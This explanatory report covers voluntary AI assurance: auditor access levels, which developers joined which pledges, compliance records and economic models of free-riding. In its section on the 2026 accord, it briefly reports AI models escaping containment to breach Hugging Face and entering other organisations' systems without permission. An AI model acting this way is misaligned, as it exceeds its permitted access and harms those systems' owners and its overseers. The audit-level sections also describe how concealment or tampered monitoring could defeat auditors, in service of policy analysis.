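# Enforcement gaps in voluntary AI assurance: what happens when developers decline to take part

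## What is voluntary AI assurance, and who can stay outside it?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge about the safety of the most capable AI models. The companies promised, among other things, to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety controls. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’* (2026). The accord sets no penalties or timeline.

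AI assurance is evidence from testing, auditing or certification that an AI system or its developer meets stated safety and security claims. Customers, regulators and insurers cannot easily see inside an AI company, and assurance gives them something to rely on besides the company's own word. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, uses the term more broadly, for techniques that measure the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of AI products, services, organisations or even professionals. It describes a young field in which audit standards and the criteria for accrediting auditors are still evolving.

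Much of this checking depends on consent. A voluntary regime, such as a pledge, a testing agreement with a government office, or a code of practice, binds only those who choose to join it. Trump called the September accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which is a fair description of its force. Even the government review of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A developer that has not joined a regime, for whatever reason, is an outsider to it.

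### Evaluation, verification and audit

Press reports and company statements often use these words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between them, and its vocabulary is the most careful available for this subject. The paper argues for more assessment of AI models, and several of its more than forty contributors come from organisations that do such work for a living. That is a reason for some caution about its recommendations, but less about its definitions.

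An evaluation, in this usage, is any activity that measures or characterises the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it, such as running tests to see whether a model can write working code for a cyberattack. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers work that involves either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

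Brundage and colleagues add two conditions for frontier developers, the companies building general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. The auditor must be a third party and must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

That second condition makes consent so important. Anyone can buy access to a commercial chatbot and test it, but nobody outside the company can confirm a training figure, or find out who approved a release and over what objections, unless the company opens its records. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and found that most third-party evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with greater access typically got it under confidential contracts whose terms differed. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and participation was concentrated among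 a few developers.

The paper's answer to refusal is that an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as established auditing standards already provide. This works against a company that hires an auditor and then withholds a file, but a company that never hired one has no audit report in which the inference could appear.

The vocabulary also shows how loose the September accord's requirement is. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) paraphrases it as asking for "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A small team with three weeks of access to one model could plausibly satisfy that wording, and so could an audit firm that spends years inside the company.

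### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make such differences visible. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, the auditor sees more information and takes less on trust.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, is a check of one system that takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor has black-box access, which means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs without seeing its internal workings. The auditor can also try several versions, read the model's intermediate reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. The company supplies written statements, an organisation chart and a limited amount of internal information. The auditor can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but cannot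 detect intentional concealment and still largely accepts what the company says about itself. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits of this kind.

An AAL-1 finding can also be correct for the audited system but not for the company as a whole. Frontier developers run many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit may show that the flagship is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, one form of what they term an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it stood for the whole.

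AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least and rests mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. It requires gray-box access (a partial view of the model's internals), samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers get. The auditor can then say, for example, that the company's internal capability results are reproducible and that it followed its own release procedure for this deployment. An audit at this level should reveal negligence and cherry-picked results, but probably not a hidden training run or a fraud confined to areas the auditor didn't sample.

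At AAL-3, high assurance, all of the company's activities are in scope by default. The auditors have white-box access, meaning full access to the internals of all models, and they stay for years, with authority to examine any system, process or decision. Their fee must come from a source other than the company. They can conclude that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size took place, provided the accounting of computing power is good enough. Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties, could still defeat them.

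AAL-4, very high assurance, borrows from arms control. Auditors would assume that the company is well funded and actively trying to cheat. They would rely on tamper-evident logs, hardware that can prove what it has been running, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same facts. Auditors could then conclude, with enough confidence to support an agreement between rival states, that the company is keeping to specified restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion.

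In January 2026 only AAL-1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become workable by the middle of the year if there was investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

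All four levels apply only to a company that has agreed to be audited. Successively higher levels protect against error, then carelessness, then fraud, but none protects against a company that declines to take part. The higher levels also need more cooperation than the lower ones, because they require more access and more of the company's time.

### The participation gap and the compliance gap

A voluntary regime can leave risk uncovered for two reasons. The first is the participation gap, the risk that remains because some developers never join. If six companies hire rigorous outside auditors and a seventh with equally capable models does not, even excellent audits of the six provide no information about the seventh company's models.

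The compliance gap is the risk that remains because developers that joined break their promises. For example, a company might sign a pledge to hire an external auditor and a year later have hired nobody. Under the September accord, it would be hard to say when that company broke its pledge, because the text sets no deadline.

Better audits, published results and penalties for broken promises act on companies that have joined, while an outsider needs either a reason to join or a rule that applies without its agreement. Stricter requirements for members can also discourage outsiders from joining. Had the accord demanded AAL-3, with auditors on site for years and paid by someone else, cheating would have been much harder, but presumably fewer companies would have signed. The light text drew six signatures. Its drafters may have seen law as a later step, since the accord says it may in time make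 sense to write its measures into laws and regulations, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

A company can be inside one regime and outside another. Microsoft and Amazon, outsiders to the 2026 accord, were among the first companies to join the White House commitments of 2023. The main voluntary regimes since then are these:

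| Regime | Date | Who could join | What those who join promise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary AI commitments | July 2023 | Companies invited by the White House; seven at first | Internal and external security testing before release | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | AI companies from any country; 16 at launch | A published safety framework with limits on severe risks | None |
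| Testing agreements with CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (then the US AI Safety Institute) | From August 2024 | Developers that negotiate an agreement; OpenAI and Anthropic first | Government access to models for testing, before and after release | None made public |
| GPAI Code (EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice) | July 2025 | Any provider of general-purpose AI models | Transparency and copyright measures; safety and security measures for the most capable models | None for declining; the EU AI Act applies either way |
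| US pre-release review framework | June 2026 | Developers of "covered frontier models" | Government review before release | None for declining |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Frontier AI companies; six signed | Four layers of control, including an external auditor or evaluator | None |

### Five kinds of outsider

A tool that works on one developer outside voluntary assurance may do nothing to another, so it helps to test each tool against a few distinct cases. The cases overlap. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for download, is both a foreign developer and a publisher of open weights.

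A domestic company that refuses to take part is the easiest for a government to reach, because its staff, its assets and many of its customers are within that government's jurisdiction. If it stays outside, it does so because nothing has yet made joining compulsory or worthwhile. Brundage and colleagues observe that some developers may see a short-term market advantage in cutting corners, but a company's absence from a particular list does not prove that it has cut them. Microsoft and Amazon both have their own safety policies, which Brundage and colleagues include in their comparison of what company policies cover.

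A foreign developer's models may be available in a country while its records and executives remain abroad. Brundage and colleagues name China as the most notable example of a country that produces a significant amount of frontier AI but lags on third-party assessment. Some safety work exists there, such as the risk management framework for frontier models that Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. An American or European auditor would still need permission to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and both governments might object.

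A new or fast-moving firm may stay outside voluntary assurance more because of timing than unwillingness. It may have reached the frontier after the pledges were signed, or it may release models faster than anyone can audit them. An AAL-2 audit takes months, but a company can give a model a new tool or relax a filter in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that such seemingly modest changes can materially alter how dangerous a system is, and that an audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

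Testers can study an open-weight model without the publisher's permission, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. But anyone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. Brundage and colleagues confine their framework largely to closed models, partly because open-weight models present different obstacles to access and different safeguards for an auditor to examine. A company that publishes weights can still take part in voluntary assurance. OpenAI, for example, had third parties review its safety work before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

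Last, a company may use its models only internally. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that does not prioritise releasing products to outside customers. Such a company has no buyers who might insist on an audit and no public product that outsiders could test. The same can be true of part of the work of companies that sell to the public, since they may keep their most dangerous systems for their own use. Outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, so they have less idea what to ask about than they do with a released one.

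## Who has stayed outside, and have the companies inside kept their promises?

The White House commitments of 2023 have the most detailed public record of any voluntary regime in AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen participating companies against their promises. The later regimes have thinner records, and the newest has almost none.

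### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer joined.

All sixteen companies made the same eight commitments. They would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect their model weights, the trained parameters needed to copy a model. They would pay outsiders to report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They would also research risks to society and work on society's greatest challenges. On a literal reading, none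 of these commitments covered any model already on the market. The July text applied to models more powerful than anything then released, and the September text to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the White House text and worth one point or nothing. One of the four indicators for the commitment on societal risks, for instance, was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator, agreed on 363, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

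The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only about five months before the cut-off.

Early signatories scored much higher than late ones, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's ordinary business. The six top scorers were also the six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of frontier AI. Its members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. If Wang and colleagues are right, the high scores reflect which companies the White House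 approached first more than any change the pledge brought about.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the sixteen companies averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The second-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. That result is harder to excuse, because a company has no reason to hide a bounty it wants people to claim. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the text.

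A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons to say little about how it protects its model weights. Some commitments also fit some signatories poorly, since several of them build few models of their own.

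Other scoring choices favoured the companies. Labelling of AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even where the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. So 53% could understate or overstate what the companies did, and it cannot show how much of it they would have done anyway.

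### The Seoul safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, each company would set out which risks it considered intolerable, how it would measure them, and what it would do as a model approached its risk thresholds. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The promise was looser on outside checking, requiring companies only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models.

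Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Three of the twenty are Chinese. Zhipu AI signed at the launch, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined afterwards. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, did not sign.

In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM, Mistral, Samsung and all three Chinese companies, had not published one. Most of the twelve met the deadline, several in the last days before it.

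xAI met it only in form. In February 2025 it released a draft that applied to unspecified future systems and promised a revised version within three months. The final version appeared in August.

Publication is also the easy part of the Seoul promise to check, because anyone can look for a framework on a company's website. Checking whether the company followed it when a release date was close requires access to internal records, and the Seoul text gave nobody that access.

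### The EU code: one refusal and one partial signature

The European Commission published the GPAI Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, included 26 companies that accepted all three chapters. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many small European firms. No Chinese developer was on the list.

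Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that the rules would hold back frontier model development in Europe and the European companies hoping to build on those models. He pointed to an open letter in which large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause.

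xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would do serious harm to innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, as Meta has to for all its duties under the Act.

Some of the companies that signed had similar complaints. When Google announced that it would sign, it warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI, and it singled out departures from existing copyright law and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Meta shared some of these objections but did not sign, so the objections alone do not explain why it stayed out.

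A simple list of names also understates xAI's partial signature. The company accepted the chapter on severe risks, and the two chapters it declined have less to do with whether a model is dangerous.

### Testing agreements with the US government

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to let the US government test their models. Their August 2024 agreements gave what was then the US AI Safety Institute direct access to the models to assess their risks. Because of these agreements, Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with government. All sixteen companies belonged to the institute's much larger consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information.

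The institute became CAISI in 2025. The second round of agreements came in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could evaluate their capabilities and security before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Neither round included Amazon, Meta or Nvidia.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

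Meta turned down the European code but wrote much of the American accord of September 2026. The idea came out of a conversation between its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft round before the White House lunch the following week. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. This account comes from *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, whose sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect.

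Despite its title, the accord covers the frontier models that companies train and deploy now. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as *AISN #83* points out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Mascellino describes its four layers. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors,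 and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

All four layers are part of the company or answer to it. The company picks and hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board. No layer requires the auditor's findings to be published or sent to the government, and a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six signatories already followed several of the accord's practices. Five of them (all but xAI) had promised outside red-teaming in 2023, though an audit of a company's controls goes further than that. Their existing controls had not always worked. OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got past an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the open web. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models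 entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. Given that record, an outside opinion on whether the controls work would be useful, provided somebody outside the company could read it.

Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, and we cannot tell from this whether they objected to the text, wanted more time or had some other reason. Microsoft, at least, had agreed to government testing four months earlier, so its absence does not amount to a general refusal to be checked. Zuckerberg presented the text as something "the whole industry could come to", so more companies may yet sign.

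At first nobody was in charge of following up. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. By December the Super Intelligence Force, an administration task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, was doing that job. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates with them. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

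By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how and when it will put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same date it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

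These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. If a signatory has no auditor on 1 January, it will have missed a deadline that the White House announced. But as Stan (2026) observes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, a signed contract is enough to meet the deadline, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish. Even the lightest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose takes a few weeks to a few months. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have one month before the board committee meets, so the first compliance reviews may have little audit evidence to go on. Each company is also reviewed by its own board committee.

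In their study of the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that the next set be precise, target the right companies, and be open to public verification. The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, since it addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models and leaves out companies like Salesforce. It has become more precise since December, though it doesn't specify the depth of the audit or the auditor's qualifications. It has made almost no progress on public verification. Wang and colleagues had suggested that companies publish a report, six months after signing, on what they had done for each commitment, but the only public statement due under the December dates is an announcement of plans.

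### How large are the two gaps?

The participation gap differs from list to list. The table shows where nine developers stand. The European column follows the Commission's first list, and the CAISI column covers the two rounds described above.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | GPAI Code, August 2025 | CAISI testing | White House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2024 | Yes |
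| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2026 | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | 2026 | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, after launch | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in all five. Every large American developer in the table is in at least three, counting xAI's partial signature. The participation gap among these companies is therefore mostly about which promises each has made. Meta and Amazon, for example, promised outside red-teaming in 2023 but joined neither round of government testing agreements.

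The gap is much wider for Chinese developers. Three signed at Seoul, but none of the three had a published framework on METR's list in March 2025, and DeepSeek is absent from every column. The 2023 White House commitments do not cover Chinese developers' models either, but companies joined by invitation, so this does not show that the developers refused.

It is harder to measure how far companies have fallen short of their promises. For 2023, outsiders could find no public evidence for nearly half of what the average company had promised. Eight of twenty Seoul signatories had still not met a simple deadline a month after it passed. The accord has no compliance record before the end of December. These figures measure different things and cannot be added up. They also all depend on what companies chose to publish, so a company that does the work without publishing it looks the same as one that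 does nothing.

That makes it hard to say which gap is larger. The signatories that matter most for severe risk tend to have better records, which suggests that non-compliance is worst among the companies where it matters least. But the security of model weights was the weakest area of the 2023 commitments, and a thief who steals a dangerous model's weights bypasses every other safeguard the company has. Even the three best companies could show only two of the three measures in that area.

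### The case for voluntary regimes

The most obvious argument for the accord is its speed. It went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, by which time the models had changed greatly. The accord was quick partly because it asked for little that was new. Still, a government that wants a written agreement while a problem is new has few quicker options.

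The other advantage of voluntary measures is flexibility. Wang and colleagues criticize these measures but grant that they let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal, pursue aims other than reducing legal risk, and keep one approach across countries with different laws. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, said of the accord that companies need latitude to innovate, including to find better ways to make models safe. This argument has some force because nobody yet knows what a thorough audit of a frontier developer should contain, and a statute that prescribed a method in 2023 would probably have prescribed the wrong one.

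Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach outright, telling the same reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. The evidence does not settle the dispute because, as Wang and colleagues point out, most of these policies, both voluntary and mandatory, are too recent for anyone to have tested one approach against the other.

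Voluntary practice can also serve as a basis for law. The companies that joined in 2023 said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks on their own initiative that year, and the Seoul signatories promised in 2024 to publish theirs. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. By then legislators had a dozen working examples to draw on. The statute applies to any developer that meets its thresholds, including one that signed nothing at Seoul.

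## Why would a developer decline to take part?

A developer that joins a voluntary regime has to spend money, accept delays and disclose information. In return, it may gain a better reputation, customers who want evidence of safety, a say in the rules and a lower chance of stricter laws. Two companies that care equally about safety can weigh these factors differently, so one may join while the other declines.

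For a large company, money is probably the least important reason to decline. Disclosure is harder to accept, because the records that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see could help a competitor or a thief if they leaked. Delay matters most when a new model would lead the market for only a few months.

Some benefits go only to members, such as sales to a hospital that insists on an audit. Others reach the whole industry, including developers that decline to take part. If a pledge persuades legislators to hold off on regulation, outsiders are spared too, and if audits prevent an accident that would have turned the public against AI, every developer keeps its customers. Jennifer Nash, writing about the environmental codes of American trade associations, notes that firms can enjoy many collective benefits, such as the results of lobbying, without joining.

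Avoiding harsher law is therefore a reason to join mainly for a company that thinks the scheme would collapse without its membership. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) cites work showing that such a company may join, even while others free-ride, if membership costs less than the regulation that would follow a collapse.

### How the comparison differs among outsiders

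The same regime can be easy for one developer to join and nearly impossible for another. The table lists the likely drawbacks and benefits for the five kinds of outsider.

| Outsider | Main costs of joining | Main benefits of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic company that refuses | Disclosure of trade secrets; delay to releases | Customers, a say in the rules, less risk of harsher law |
| Foreign developer | Disclosure to another country's assessors, perhaps against its own government's wishes | Buyers who would otherwise distrust it; little say in the rules |
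| New or fast-moving firm | Delay; staff time it can hardly spare | Credibility that older rivals already have |
| Publisher of open weights | Promises about monitoring and withdrawal that it cannot keep after release | Adoption by cautious businesses; an answer to calls for restrictions |
| Company that uses its models only internally | Disclosure of unreleased research | Trust among investors, staff and officials; no customers to win |

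A domestic company has the most to gain from taking part, so its refusal usually means that it strongly wants to protect its secrets or avoid delay, or that it expects to enjoy the shared benefits anyway. A company with no outside customers would gain almost nothing commercially. A foreign developer may want the customers but be unable to accept the inspection. Offering all of them a better logo or a cheaper audit would probably persuade only the new firm and perhaps some publishers of open weights.

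### A worked example with ten developers

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, which is easy to restate for AI companies.

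Suppose there are ten identical developers. Each can act, for example by paying for a thorough outside audit and fixing the problems it reveals. Acting costs a developer 10 and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 3, because a serious accident at any one company would hurt them all. A developer that acts alone loses 7, so none acts. If all ten act, each receives 30, pays 10 and nets 20.

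Now suppose some of them form a group whose members act only if doing so leaves the group better off. Three members would each gain 9 and lose 10, so a group of three does nothing. Four would each gain 12 and lose 10, so a group of four acts.

| Members | Do they act? | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 12 | 80 |
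| 5 | Yes | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | Yes | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | Yes | 20 | – | 200 |

Participation is stable when four of the ten developers take part. Each of the four gets 2, and each developer that stays out gets 12. If one of the four left, the other three would stop too, and the one that left would get 0. A fifth developer would get only 5 by joining, so it stays out. The ten developers together get 80 out of a possible 200.

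In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 10/3, so four developers join. Barrett concludes that the more there is to gain from full participation, the fewer will take part. If each developer's action were worth 6 to every developer instead of 3, full participation would give each of them 50, but only two would join. Two members would find it worthwhile to act, so a third could leave without stopping them. If each action were worth only 1.1, all ten would join and each would gain 1.

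A penalty on outsiders changes the result. Once the group is acting, a developer that joins pays 10 and gets 3 back from its own action, a net cost of 7, so any penalty above 7 makes joining the better choice. With a penalty of 8, the fifth developer would get 4 outside and 5 inside, so it joins. Each later developer also gains 1 by joining, up to the tenth, which would get 19 outside and 20 inside. All ten join, nobody pays the penalty, and each nets 20. A members-only benefit worth more than 7, such as access to a large contract, would work equally well.

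However, the penalty does not get a scheme started. Barrett (2000) observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when members sanction non-members, each country prefers to join if a significant number of others do. When a scheme has few members, hardly anyone can impose the sanction. A government can solve this problem for companies by setting the penalty itself.

### What the example assumes

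The example assumes that developers are identical, that each either acts fully or does nothing, that nobody can keep outsiders from sharing the benefit, that everyone can see who has acted, and that members keep their word. It also leaves out any business that outsiders might take from members.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) sets out another version of Barrett's model, in which each of ten countries chooses how much pollution to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. Three countries sign, and they achieve about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring. In both versions, a small group does the work and a larger group benefits. The number of signatories differs, so the earlier figure of four is not a forecast for AI.

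Barrett himself warns that the theory should be applied to firms with care. If the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign contracts that courts will enforce, so their agreements need not be self-enforcing. If the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly.

A developer's size also affects whether it joins. Suppose one large developer gains 11 from each action because it has more customers and a better-known name to protect. It would act alone for a net gain of 1, and the nine smaller developers could collect 3 each without joining. A small developer that got back only 1 from its own action would join only if it faced a penalty above 9. More than one group can be stable when participants differ, as FAO notes, so it is hard to predict who will join.

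### Adverse selection: joining for cover

People outside an AI company often cannot see whether it has acted. This creates a different problem, called adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want. If a scheme neither checks its members nor expels any, a company with poor practices can join, do little, and look much like a careful one. It may also gain more from joining, because it is more likely to end up in court or before an angry regulator, where it can cite its membership as evidence of care.

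The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Members assessed themselves each year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short.

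In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested which firms joined Responsible Care and whether joining changed their emissions. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions whether or not they belong to a scheme. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

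Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. But large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that specialised in chemicals also joined more often. Like the large developer in the example above, these companies lose most when the whole industry has a bad name. Responsible Care seems to have attracted both companies with a reputation to protect and companies that wanted to deflect criticism of their pollution.

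In the simpler of two statistical tests, members of Responsible Care became cleaner more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was not statistically significant in the stricter test, which controlled for fixed differences between firms. But that test relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little information about the effect of membership. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that Responsible Care helped its members improve, but only weak evidence that it held them back.

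Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions noticeably faster than before, while members' pace changed little or not at all. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also note that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier, and that the study did not measure other things the codes covered, such as preparation for accidents.

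Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash followed this up in 2003 by comparing four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox and Nash suggest that expulsion likely explains the difference, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

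Nobody has shown the same pattern among AI developers. The White House chose whom to invite in 2023, which limited poor performers' ability to opt in, and Wang and colleagues found that the first companies invited had the better records. The September accord is more exposed to the problem because it has no procedure for expelling anyone and its audit clause is loose. A study like King and Lenox's would be impossible for AI today because no public record measures members and non-members in the same way.

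Lenox also describes "loners", firms that behave well but do not join. Some have their own management systems, which a scheme would disrupt, and some fear that membership would link them with worse companies. A careful AI developer could stay out of a weak pledge for the same reason.

### Voluntary programmes that worked

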